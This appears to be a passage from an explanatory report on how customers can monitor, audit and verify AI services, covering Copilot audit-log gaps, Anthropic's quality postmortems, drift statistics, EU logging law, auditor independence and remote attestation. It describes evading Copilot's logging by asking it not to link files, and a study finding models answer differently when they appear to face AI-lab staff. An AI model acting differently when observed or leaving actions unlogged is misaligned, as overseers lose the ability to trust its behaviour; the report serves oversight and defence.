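The chain also can't show events that the software never recorded. If the assistant opens a file and the software writes no entry, the next event becomes the next entry, and all the codes are correct even though the log is incomplete.

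### The gap in Copilot's audit log

This kind of omission happened in Microsoft 365 Copilot. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, which sells security training and monitoring, was trying to generate audit entries to test a product. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing that it had opened one. He then found that he could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read confidential files without leaving the usual record.

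Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had begun to change. Microsoft told him it would release the full fix on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. It rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and said it would not issue a CVE, the public reference number that security teams use to track flaws. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers.

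Microsoft's reason was that the fix would reach Copilot automatically, so customers didn't need to do anything. That justified not asking them to install an update, but the fix didn't restore the missing log entries. A hospital that had used the log to check who had read a patient's file would have needed to know that its answer might be wrong. Korman accepts that Microsoft's decision followed its policy for flaws rated below "critical", but thinks the policy is wrong.

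Microsoft also had an earlier warning. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, founder of an AI startup, described the logging errors at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, a year before the fix.

Korman concludes that the logs of organisations using Copilot were probably wrong. His evidence shows that entries could go missing by accident, but not how often they did. He no longer had a record of the time it happened by accident, because Copilot had shortened his chat history. Microsoft rated the flaw and fixed it, which supports his account of the flaw.

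Customers can look for such gaps by doing something the vendor says it logs, then checking that the entry appears. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes such a test by the monitoring company Datadog. Its researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it, then waited 24 hours and compared the log with the list of events Microsoft says it records. Four kinds of event were missing from the log. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, switched off the recording of conversations and extracted its data as an anonymous visitor, without those changes appearing in the log.

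Microsoft fixed the logging by early October 2025, and Datadog confirmed that all four events appeared, but two of them were missing again in November. Datadog still found them unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog sells products that search such logs, so it benefits from publicity about them, but its test is simple enough for a customer to repeat. The insurer should repeat it regularly, because a single test in October would have missed the November failure.

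### Noticing a silent change

Logs record individual events. To find out whether the assistant is getting worse, somebody also has to judge its answers over time. Its accuracy can drift even if the vendor changes nothing, for example because doctors start using a new form.

One method is for the insurer to put the same 300 past reports through the assistant every Monday and check whether each summary names the right illness. Suppose the assistant got six wrong last week and 15 wrong this week, with three of last week's errors corrected and 12 new ones. If the assistant had not changed, each of those 15 differences would have been equally likely to be a correction or a new error, and the chance of 12 or more being new errors would be about 1.8%. The insurer would have good reason to ask the vendor what it had changed.

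A fixed test set can't detect a change in the insurer's own cases. If more of the incoming reports are handwritten, the Monday score will stay the same while the real error rate rises. The insurer therefore also needs people to review a random sample of current summaries, not only the ones handlers complain about, because handlers miss some errors. If reviewers find more errors in the sample but the Monday score hasn't worsened, the insurer should look first at what has changed in the reports it receives.

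Reviewers can also become stricter or more lenient. Mixing in a few old summaries with known errors will show whether they have.

**How many outputs to review.** Suppose the assistant normally makes errors in 2% of summaries, and the insurer wants to know if the rate has risen to 5%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of summaries it needs is

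*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95)) / (0.05 − 0.02)]² ≈ 190

The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% detection rate. In practice the insurer could review 200 summaries, which takes about four days at 50 a day, and raise an alarm if it finds eight or more errors. An assistant with a 2% error rate would set off the alarm about 5% of the time, and one with a 5% error rate about 79% of the time.

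If the insurer repeats this test every four working days, it will run about 60 a year and should expect three false alarms. It also has to wait for the end of each batch, even if an update causes many errors. A cumulative sum chart, which factories have used since the 1950s, avoids the wait by keeping a running score. In this example, each error adds 29 points, each correct summary subtracts one, and the score never falls below zero. The score usually stays low at a 2% error rate but rises by an average of about half a point per summary at 5%. If an update made half the summaries wrong, the score would pass 100 after about eight summaries. The insurer can choose the alarm level by simulating how often an assistant with a 2% error rate would reach it.

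These methods all require somebody to decide what the right answer was. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable reference answers as a major barrier to monitoring. The people they consulted also had no agreed way to decide what error rate is normal, how large a change should trigger a response, or how often to check.

### How Anthropic's own checks missed three faults

Vendors can miss a decline in the quality of their AI's answers, even though they have far more data than their customers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that had made Claude's answers worse.

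| Began in 2025 | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Fix began on 4 September and reached Anthropic's own service by 16 September |
| 25 August | A wrong setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code | Reversed on 2 September |
| 25–26 August | A shortcut for finding the most likely next tokens sometimes lost the likeliest one | Reversed for one model on 4 September and another on 12 September |

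The shortcut had been faulty for some time. In December 2024 Anthropic had found that its software occasionally dropped the most likely token because parts of the calculation rounded numbers differently, and had added a workaround. In August it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had solved the underlying problem. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in the shortcut. This fault appeared only under certain conditions, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

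The misdirected requests were hard to notice at first because they made up only about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the number, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one person could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed none. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misdirected.

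A customer checking a sample of summaries would probably have missed the early stage too. Suppose a misdirected request had a 20% chance of an error instead of 2%. With 0.8% of requests misdirected, the overall error rate would have risen only from 2% to 2.14%. To detect that rise at the same false alarm rate and power as before, the insurer would have needed to review about 60,000 summaries. If 16% of requests had stayed misdirected, about 200 summaries would have been enough.

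Anthropic gives several reasons why its own evaluations missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer could still pass a test. Test results also varied widely between runs, and Anthropic says it relied on them too heavily. It hadn't been running quality tests continuously on the systems that served customers, but it promised to start. Its privacy rules limited when engineers could read conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so they had trouble finding examples to investigate.

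Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation in late August because the complaints kept coming and became more frequent. They spiked on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the spike with that day's traffic change. Later reports about Claude Opus 3 led it to reverse the faulty code for that model too. Anthropic added Opus 3 to its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September and declared the incident resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the earliest fault began.

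Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't verify this from its account because they have no access to the servers. But the company explains the observed symptoms in unusual detail and admits mistakes. It also gives dates, so if the insurer had used Sonnet 4 and kept dated logs, it could have rechecked the summaries from those weeks.

### The same problem in 2026

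In April 2026 Anthropic published a similar account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the servers and models were working normally, but three changes to the software around them had made Claude Code worse.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long delays made the program seem frozen. It told users through a message in the product, but most kept the new default, and many complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced an update meant to discard old reasoning just once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept discarding reasoning for the rest of the session, so Claude lost track of the reasons for its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. On 16 April it added a hidden instruction to keep answers short. It removed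 the instruction four days later, after a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop in one evaluation.

Neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems at first. Some staff were using a different version from the public, and an unrelated display change hid the forgetting fault in most sessions. Anthropic says that users who sent in specific examples helped it find the causes. According to Fortune (2026), several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". One user welcomed the explanation but doubted that Anthropic had fixed everything.

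A log that recorded only the model's name would have shown no change when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning level. A weekly test that started a new session each time could also have missed the forgetting fault, because no session would have sat idle for an hour. Sending the questions directly to the model through Anthropic's developer service would not have helped either, because none of the changes affected that service. The insurer should therefore test the product its staff use, in the way they use it.

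Even a test that included the short-answer instruction might have been too small. If the 3% drop was a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks solved, a customer would need about 1,100 tasks to detect it with the false alarm rate and power used above.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed duties to keep logs and monitor AI, but they don't yet apply. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used to decide who gets a job or to price health insurance. A July 2026 amendment changed the starting dates to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

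From those dates, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The records must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. The Act doesn't prescribe a format, and it lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

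Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* states that vendors must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of customers. Customers must also monitor the system according to the vendor's instructions. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and tell the vendor and the authorities. Banks and insurers can generally meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

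A vendor's standard settings may not satisfy these rules. Microsoft, for example, keeps its audit logs of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, slightly less than six months. A customer that relied on these logs for a high-risk system would have to export the entries before they expired.

The duties apply to high-risk systems already in use before the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An assistant that only summarises claims might not count as high-risk.

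Official guidance is still at an early stage. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for vendors' monitoring plans. In the United States, Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants in total. They divide monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service runs reliably, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and wider effects on society. Their report describes what practitioners find difficult but doesn't set a standard. Participants disagreed or were unsure about basic matters, including who should do the monitoring and who should fix the problems it finds.

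### Keeping records and promising not to

The logs that help a customer investigate an error can also expose the people they describe. A gateway that stores every request will soon hold thousands of medical reports. A thief could steal them, as happened with Together AI's stored prompts, or a court could demand them. But strict limits on who can read the logs make faults harder to find, as Anthropic discovered in 2025.

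datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the Act's six months as a starting point for deciding how long to keep logs, but European data protection law also forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The Act's duty applies only to logs the company controls, and a log doesn't have to include every word of the conversation. A vendor can therefore offer zero data retention for prompts and answers while keeping a record of the time, the model version and the tools called.

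The customer can keep the full text itself, under its own access rules and deletion dates. The vendor could store a hash of each request and answer to make that copy more convincing in a dispute. If the insurer later produced the March report and summary, anyone could check them against the vendor's hashes. Each hash should also cover a long random number that only the insurer keeps. Otherwise, someone who stole the hashes could guess a short or predictable text and test the guess. If the insurer deletes its copy, the text can't be recovered from the hashes.

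## What can an independent auditor establish?

The vendor holds much of the evidence that would settle a dispute about the claims assistant, including the hidden instructions, the deletion settings and the record of which model ran in March. Vendors have good reasons not to show this evidence to every customer, but a vendor may show it to one independent auditor who promises confidentiality and publishes only the conclusions.

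An audit is a judgment against stated criteria by someone other than the vendor or the customer. Two honest auditors should agree on whether an assistant meets a clear criterion, such as naming the right illness in at least 98% of typed medical reports, but they could disagree on whether it is "safe". A SOC 2 examination is an audit in this sense, but its criteria concern the vendor's security controls. The audits described here examine an AI system or the company that built it.

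### What the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by what the auditor can access. An auditor with black-box access sees only what any customer sees. White-box access adds the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers set by training) and the values it calculates while handling a request. Grey-box access gives the auditor only some of these internals. "Outside-the-box" access covers the code, training data, documents and the results of the company's own tests.

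Black-box access can prove that a flaw exists but, as with red-teaming, can't rule one out.

An auditor with access to the model's internals can search for failures more effectively. She can calculate which words would most increase the chance that the assistant obeys a hostile instruction, rather than guess how to reword it. She can train the model a little further to see whether an ability it appears to lack is only dormant. She can also test the system's parts separately. If the model's output would leak data in every test and only a filter prevents it, a small change to the filter could cause serious leaks.

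An auditor can learn little from a model's internals about what the vendor does with prompts, since the weights are the same whether the vendor deletes a medical report or keeps it. To find out, the auditor needs access to the vendor's records and staff.

| Vendor's claim | Questions and answers only | With the model's internals | With documents, staff and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model runs | Partly, if the auditor has a trusted copy | The auditor has a trusted copy | Records show which version served which customers |
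| How well it performs | Yes, on cases like those tested | Adds little | Shows whether the vendor trained on the test cases or left out bad results |
| How it behaves when misused | Can prove a flaw but not rule one out | A stronger search for flaws | Past incidents suggest where to look |
| Where data goes | Very little | Possible traces of training on the data | Storage settings and training data, if the vendor shows all of them |
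| What changes without notice | Only if the auditor keeps testing | Exact comparison of two versions | Release records date each change |

In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's position is more plausible for performance than for the other four claims.

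*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. An auditor who reads only documents may be judging a policy that nobody follows, while the system's answers show how it behaves. Black-box access also carries less risk of exposing the vendor's secrets. The two papers are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

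### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed current scheme, which has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable models. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, and Casper is a co-author.

| Level | Time and access | What it can miss | Rough cost |
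|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, with safeguards on and off, plus some private documents | Intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; some internals, many internal records, interviews with staff | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
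| AAL-3 | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several separate teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The level describes how confident the auditor is in the findings, not how well the company behaves. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

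An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2 she repeats a sample of the company's own tests, which could expose a company that published only its best results. She also checks statistically that the model she examined is the one customers get. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 with enough investment.

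Brundage and colleagues also describe how an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead. A developer may have a flagship model, several cheaper ones and special versions for particular customers, and an auditor who tests only the flagship learns little about the others. A change of settings can also make a finding out of date, so they want each conclusion to state the version and settings it depends on, and to lapse when these change materially.

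The cost estimates are very uncertain. Even the cheapest audit would cost more than the $200,000 a year the customer paid in the earlier contract example, so few customers could commission one alone. If a vendor's 500 customers split a $600,000 audit, each would pay $1,200. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and would probably get more work if audits became normal. That is a reason to check their case for more auditing, though the co-authors are unusually frank about what each level of the scheme misses.

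### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Starting in 1996, the state required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and measured what came out of the plants' chimneys and drains.

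*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered all 473 plants that had to hire such auditors in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a reformed system and left the rest in the usual one.

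| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A common fund, 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | Independent engineers repeated 20% of the visits, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

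A proper audit cost roughly 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, but auditors and people at the plants said a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000. At that price, some auditors probably never took the measurements.

The researchers also sent engineers to repeat measurements at plants in the usual system, and found that 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed the plant meeting the legal limit. Under the reforms the figure was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a shorter paper on the same experiment, reports that auditors in the usual system put 73% of soot and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range.

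Some auditors worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reforms, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. If readings followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

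Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A comparison of the two years suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Repeating a fifth of the visits is also likely to include at least one fake if an auditor fakes many. If an auditor fakes 15 visits and each has an independent 20% chance of being repeated, the chance that none is repeated is 0.8^15, or about 3.5%.

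The researchers separately doubled government inspections at some plants, from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. The researchers thought penalties were still too many steps away from inspections. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, reports that the regulator began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015.

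### What carries over to AI

AI auditors have the same conflict of interest. They often depend on the company's goodwill for access as well as money, whereas Gujarat's auditors may not have depended on it for access. A developer that dislikes a report can refuse to show the auditor its next model.

Other features of the experiment are harder to copy in AI audits. Pollution has units and a legal limit, so an engineer who returned a week later could measure much the same thing. Two AI auditors may choose different tests, and the vendor may have updated the system between their visits. Gujarat also had more willing auditors than it needed, whereas few people are able to examine a leading AI model. Many of those people own shares in the companies that build such models.

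Some professions treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. An AI auditor with six equal clients would get about 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. They urge the industry to make progress on new ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, before the market grows.

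Vendors could adopt rechecks sooner. If a second auditor repeated a randomly chosen fifth of the first auditor's tests on a preserved copy of the same version of the system, reporting a false result would be risky even for an auditor the vendor had chosen.

### New York's law on hiring tools

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. It covers certain automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must check each tool every year for racial and gender bias, and the employer must publish the results and post a notice for applicants.

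The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from each group. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is 21/30, or 0.7. US employment regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb, so this result would raise concern. But the law sets no pass mark, and an employer could publish the 0.7 and keep using the tool. A good ratio doesn't show that the tool works, because picking candidates at random would also give a ratio close to 1.

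Auditors can go beyond this minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), whose authors have carried out audits under the law, adds criteria for how the company governs the tool and assesses its risks. Two reports described as "Local Law 144 audits" may therefore cover quite different things.

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study in which 155 student investigators checked 391 employers, found audit reports from only 18 of them (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). An outsider can't tell whether the others broke the law. Employers have considerable discretion to decide whether their tools are covered, and one that publishes nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be ignoring it. Similarly, in Gujarat, about 30% of plants submitted no audit, usually claiming that they didn't have to.

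The city's enforcement did little to clear this up. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. The city's consumer protection agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints. The fines were also small, at $500 for a first offence and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

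The agency promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. Better checks would help, but the agency would still have to find out which employers use a covered tool. A law could make that easier by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses one. An employer hiding its tool would then have to lie rather than stay silent.

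### Behaving well for the auditor

A company that knows an audit is coming could give the auditor a better version of the system than customers get, or switch on safeguards that it normally leaves off. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying fault.

The model may behave differently with an auditor even if the company does nothing. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that leading models adapt to the person they appear to be talking to. The researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's identity (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Scientific American). The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work at AI labs. The effect is harder to detect in newer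 models because they don't mention the user's identity in their written reasoning, as older models sometimes did.

An auditor can reduce these problems by hiding the test. The insurer could let her send questions through its account, mixed with its usual requests, so that neither the vendor nor the model has an obvious way to recognise them. She could then send similar reports through the account the vendor set up for the audit and compare the error rates. Suppose the assistant makes errors in 2% of summaries for the auditor's account and 5% for the insurer's. With about 460 summaries from each, she would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, at a 5% false alarm rate.

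She can also check a random sample of past summaries from the insurer's own log. The assistant wrote them during real work, so the vendor couldn't have staged them for an audit. A vendor with zero data retention can't supply such text, and one that stores prompts may need its customers' permission to show them to an auditor.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't "think" they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was less convinced, because ordinary conversations don't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor therefore needs ordinary cases to measure how the model behaves now and invented attacks to look for problems that could arise later.

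Surprise inspections serve the same purpose for records and staff, because a company can tidy its files before a visit announced three months ahead. A company can also refuse to hand over its files. Brundage and colleagues say that if it gives no good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors may.

### The position in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the White House announced deadlines. Each company is to set up a safety team and appoint an outside auditor by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum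 standards for their internal controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the dates is also awkward, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will apply. A company could meet the December deadline with anything from a three-week black-box test to an inspection lasting years.

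Some states have gone further. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the laws they passed in 2026:

- Illinois requires developers of the most capable models to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results.
- California will develop standards for AI auditors and create a register of them. Nobody outside the register may offer or carry out an AI audit.
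- Virginia told a state commission to recommend how to license auditors.

The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on some of these measures, compares AI auditors with accounting firms, which a single fraud can ruin. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron, though the risk of ruin had not stopped it from approving them.

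Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have about as much access as its own risk staff and the right to publish what they found. Anthropic could remove secret or legally privileged material from their reports, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Chiodo agrees that auditors need access to people, because even a million documents can be useless. But he expects auditors who work in a company's offices and socialise with its staff to find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the plan was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and that decisions about what to remove from the report would be political and commercial. Rotating the evaluators would reduce the risk of capture, though each new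 team would need time to learn how the company works. To limit political and commercial influence on the deletions, an outside arbiter could read the full report and rule on each one.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, sets out the general case for outside assessment in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Such assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that the company lacks. But the Center notes that it is hard to design tests that measure what the assessors want to measure, and that there is little agreement on the main risks. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, it warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public, and cites New York's hiring law as probably too narrow to change what employers did. An audit duty could do harm if a company could use a shallow report as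 a defence in court.

The new audits are unlikely to help the insurer much with its own problem. They examine the model's developer, not the company that built the claims assistant, and the Illinois law is mainly about catastrophic risks. To learn from an auditor how often the assistant is wrong, the insurer would need an audit of the assistant itself that includes an error rate in its criteria and medical reports like the insurer's in its test cases.

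## Can hardware or cryptography prove what the vendor ran?

An auditor who examines the claims assistant in March can't be sure that the same software is running in April. Some AI services now let the customer's software check what is running each time it connects, before it sends any data. The service's processor provides the evidence by signing a statement about the software it has loaded. Researchers are also developing mathematical proofs that a provider ran a particular model.

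### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps its contents hidden from the machine's operator. Intel and AMD build them into server processors, and Nvidia into some graphics chips that run AI models. An administrator at the inference provider can switch the machine off, but shouldn't be able to read the prompts inside the protected area.

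The customer can't look inside either, so it uses remote attestation to find out which program is there. Suppose the insurer sends a medical report directly to an inference provider that offers this:

1. The processor calculates a hash of the software as it loads. This hash is the "measurement".
2. The program creates a public key and a private key. The private key never leaves the protected area.
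3. The insurer's software sends a random number. The processor signs a report that covers this number, the measurement and the public key, using a signing key that the chip's maker has certified.
4. The insurer's software checks the signature, and checks that the random number is the one it just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report. It then compares the measurement with the published value for the software it expects.
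5. If everything matches, the insurer's software opens an encrypted connection that only the holder of the private key can read, and sends the medical report. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The processor measures only the first software to load. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system in which that software then checks the hashes of everything loaded after it, and the graphics chip supplies its own signed report.

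This should defeat the kind of theft Dragos inferred from its canaries, in which thieves copy requests as they arrive at a provider, because the thieves would get only encrypted text. But it protects the data only after encryption starts. The insurer's requests go first to its software vendor, and if the vendor's server does the checking, the vendor can still read and store every medical report.

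### What the customer still has to trust

The customer has to trust the chip's maker, because the chip works on readable data. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, point out that whoever designs the hardware could add a way to extract that data. Cryptographers can compute on encrypted data for simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. Trail of Bits, a security firm, reports in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an account of its work for Meta, that researchers have also shown physical attacks on AMD's and Intel's protected areas. AMD's stated threat model doesn't fully cover advanced attacks of this kind.

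Someone also has to examine the published software. This is easier with a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the published source code into exactly the program that the measurement identifies. Without one, researchers have to study the compiled program, which is much harder to read. The software that checks the measurement also needs examining, because it often comes from the vendor and could skip the check.

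Finally, the program has to do what the vendor promised. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a small imitation of an Apple service that certifies photographs. They wrote two photo-processing programs and put both on the list of approved software. With 27 test photos, both programs passed the same attestation checks and returned identical images. But one also kept about 48 KB of data from each photo, a "gradient" of the kind used to train a model. From this they could rebuild a 64-by-64-pixel version of the photo almost perfectly.

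Husain and Nguyen approved the dishonest program themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that Apple does this. The dishonest program's measurement differed from the honest one's, so someone who inspected the program could have found the extra code. But a customer whose software checked only that the program was on the approved list would have noticed nothing.

### Apple, Google and Meta

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose measurements appear in a public log, and Apple can't remove an entry from the log without detection. Apple promised to publish each version of the server software within 90 days of logging it. The servers have no remote login for staff and no general-purpose logging.

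Users can't inspect the machines, so Apple takes detailed images of their components, seals each server with a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when servers reach the data centre. Apple (2025) also published a SOC 3 report, the public counterpart of a SOC 2 report, on how it prepares these servers, so even this service relies partly on an accounting firm's opinion.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it uses the published protocol. But Apple's servers accepted some access tokens they should have refused. The researchers could reuse a "one-time" token two to five times, and the servers skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published source code. The published code is therefore an imperfect guide to what the live service does, and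 outsiders can't easily find such differences because Apple's builds are not reproducible. The findings don't mean that Apple could read anyone's prompts, since the tokens only show that a device may use the service.

Approved software can also contain ordinary bugs. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) lists a since-fixed flaw in Apple's server software that could have let an attacker with privileged network access obtain sensitive information. ThreatCluster's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that the flaw exposed usage data such as token counts, but not prompts or answers, and that its finder received a $150,000 bounty.

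In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, Nvidia graphics chips and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the evidence for components that could leak user data comes from at least two independent manufacturers. Users now depend on more companies, but one dishonest or hacked manufacturer shouldn't be able to fake that evidence alone. Apple phased in the protections over the summer, so the earliest users didn't have all of them.

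Google hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review its own service, Private AI Compute. Anderson and colleagues spent 100 person-days on the project and found that a central Google system checks the attestation, while the user's phone simply trusts a Google key. This gives strong protection against a rogue administrator, but Google as a whole could still decide to extract the data. Google also designs the AI chips. It publishes hashes of its server software, and said in November 2025 that later versions would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Until they can, users must rely mainly on Google's word and NCC Group's review.

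Meta's service performs tasks such as summarising WhatsApp messages. The user's app checks the attestation itself, against a log kept by the internet company Cloudflare. NCC Group reviewed this service too, and its report, *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), lists 21 findings, 16 of which Meta had fixed by the end of the review. The report also notes that Cloudflare has contractual duties to Meta, not to WhatsApp's users, so protecting its reputation would be Cloudflare's main reason to resist a dishonest request from Meta.

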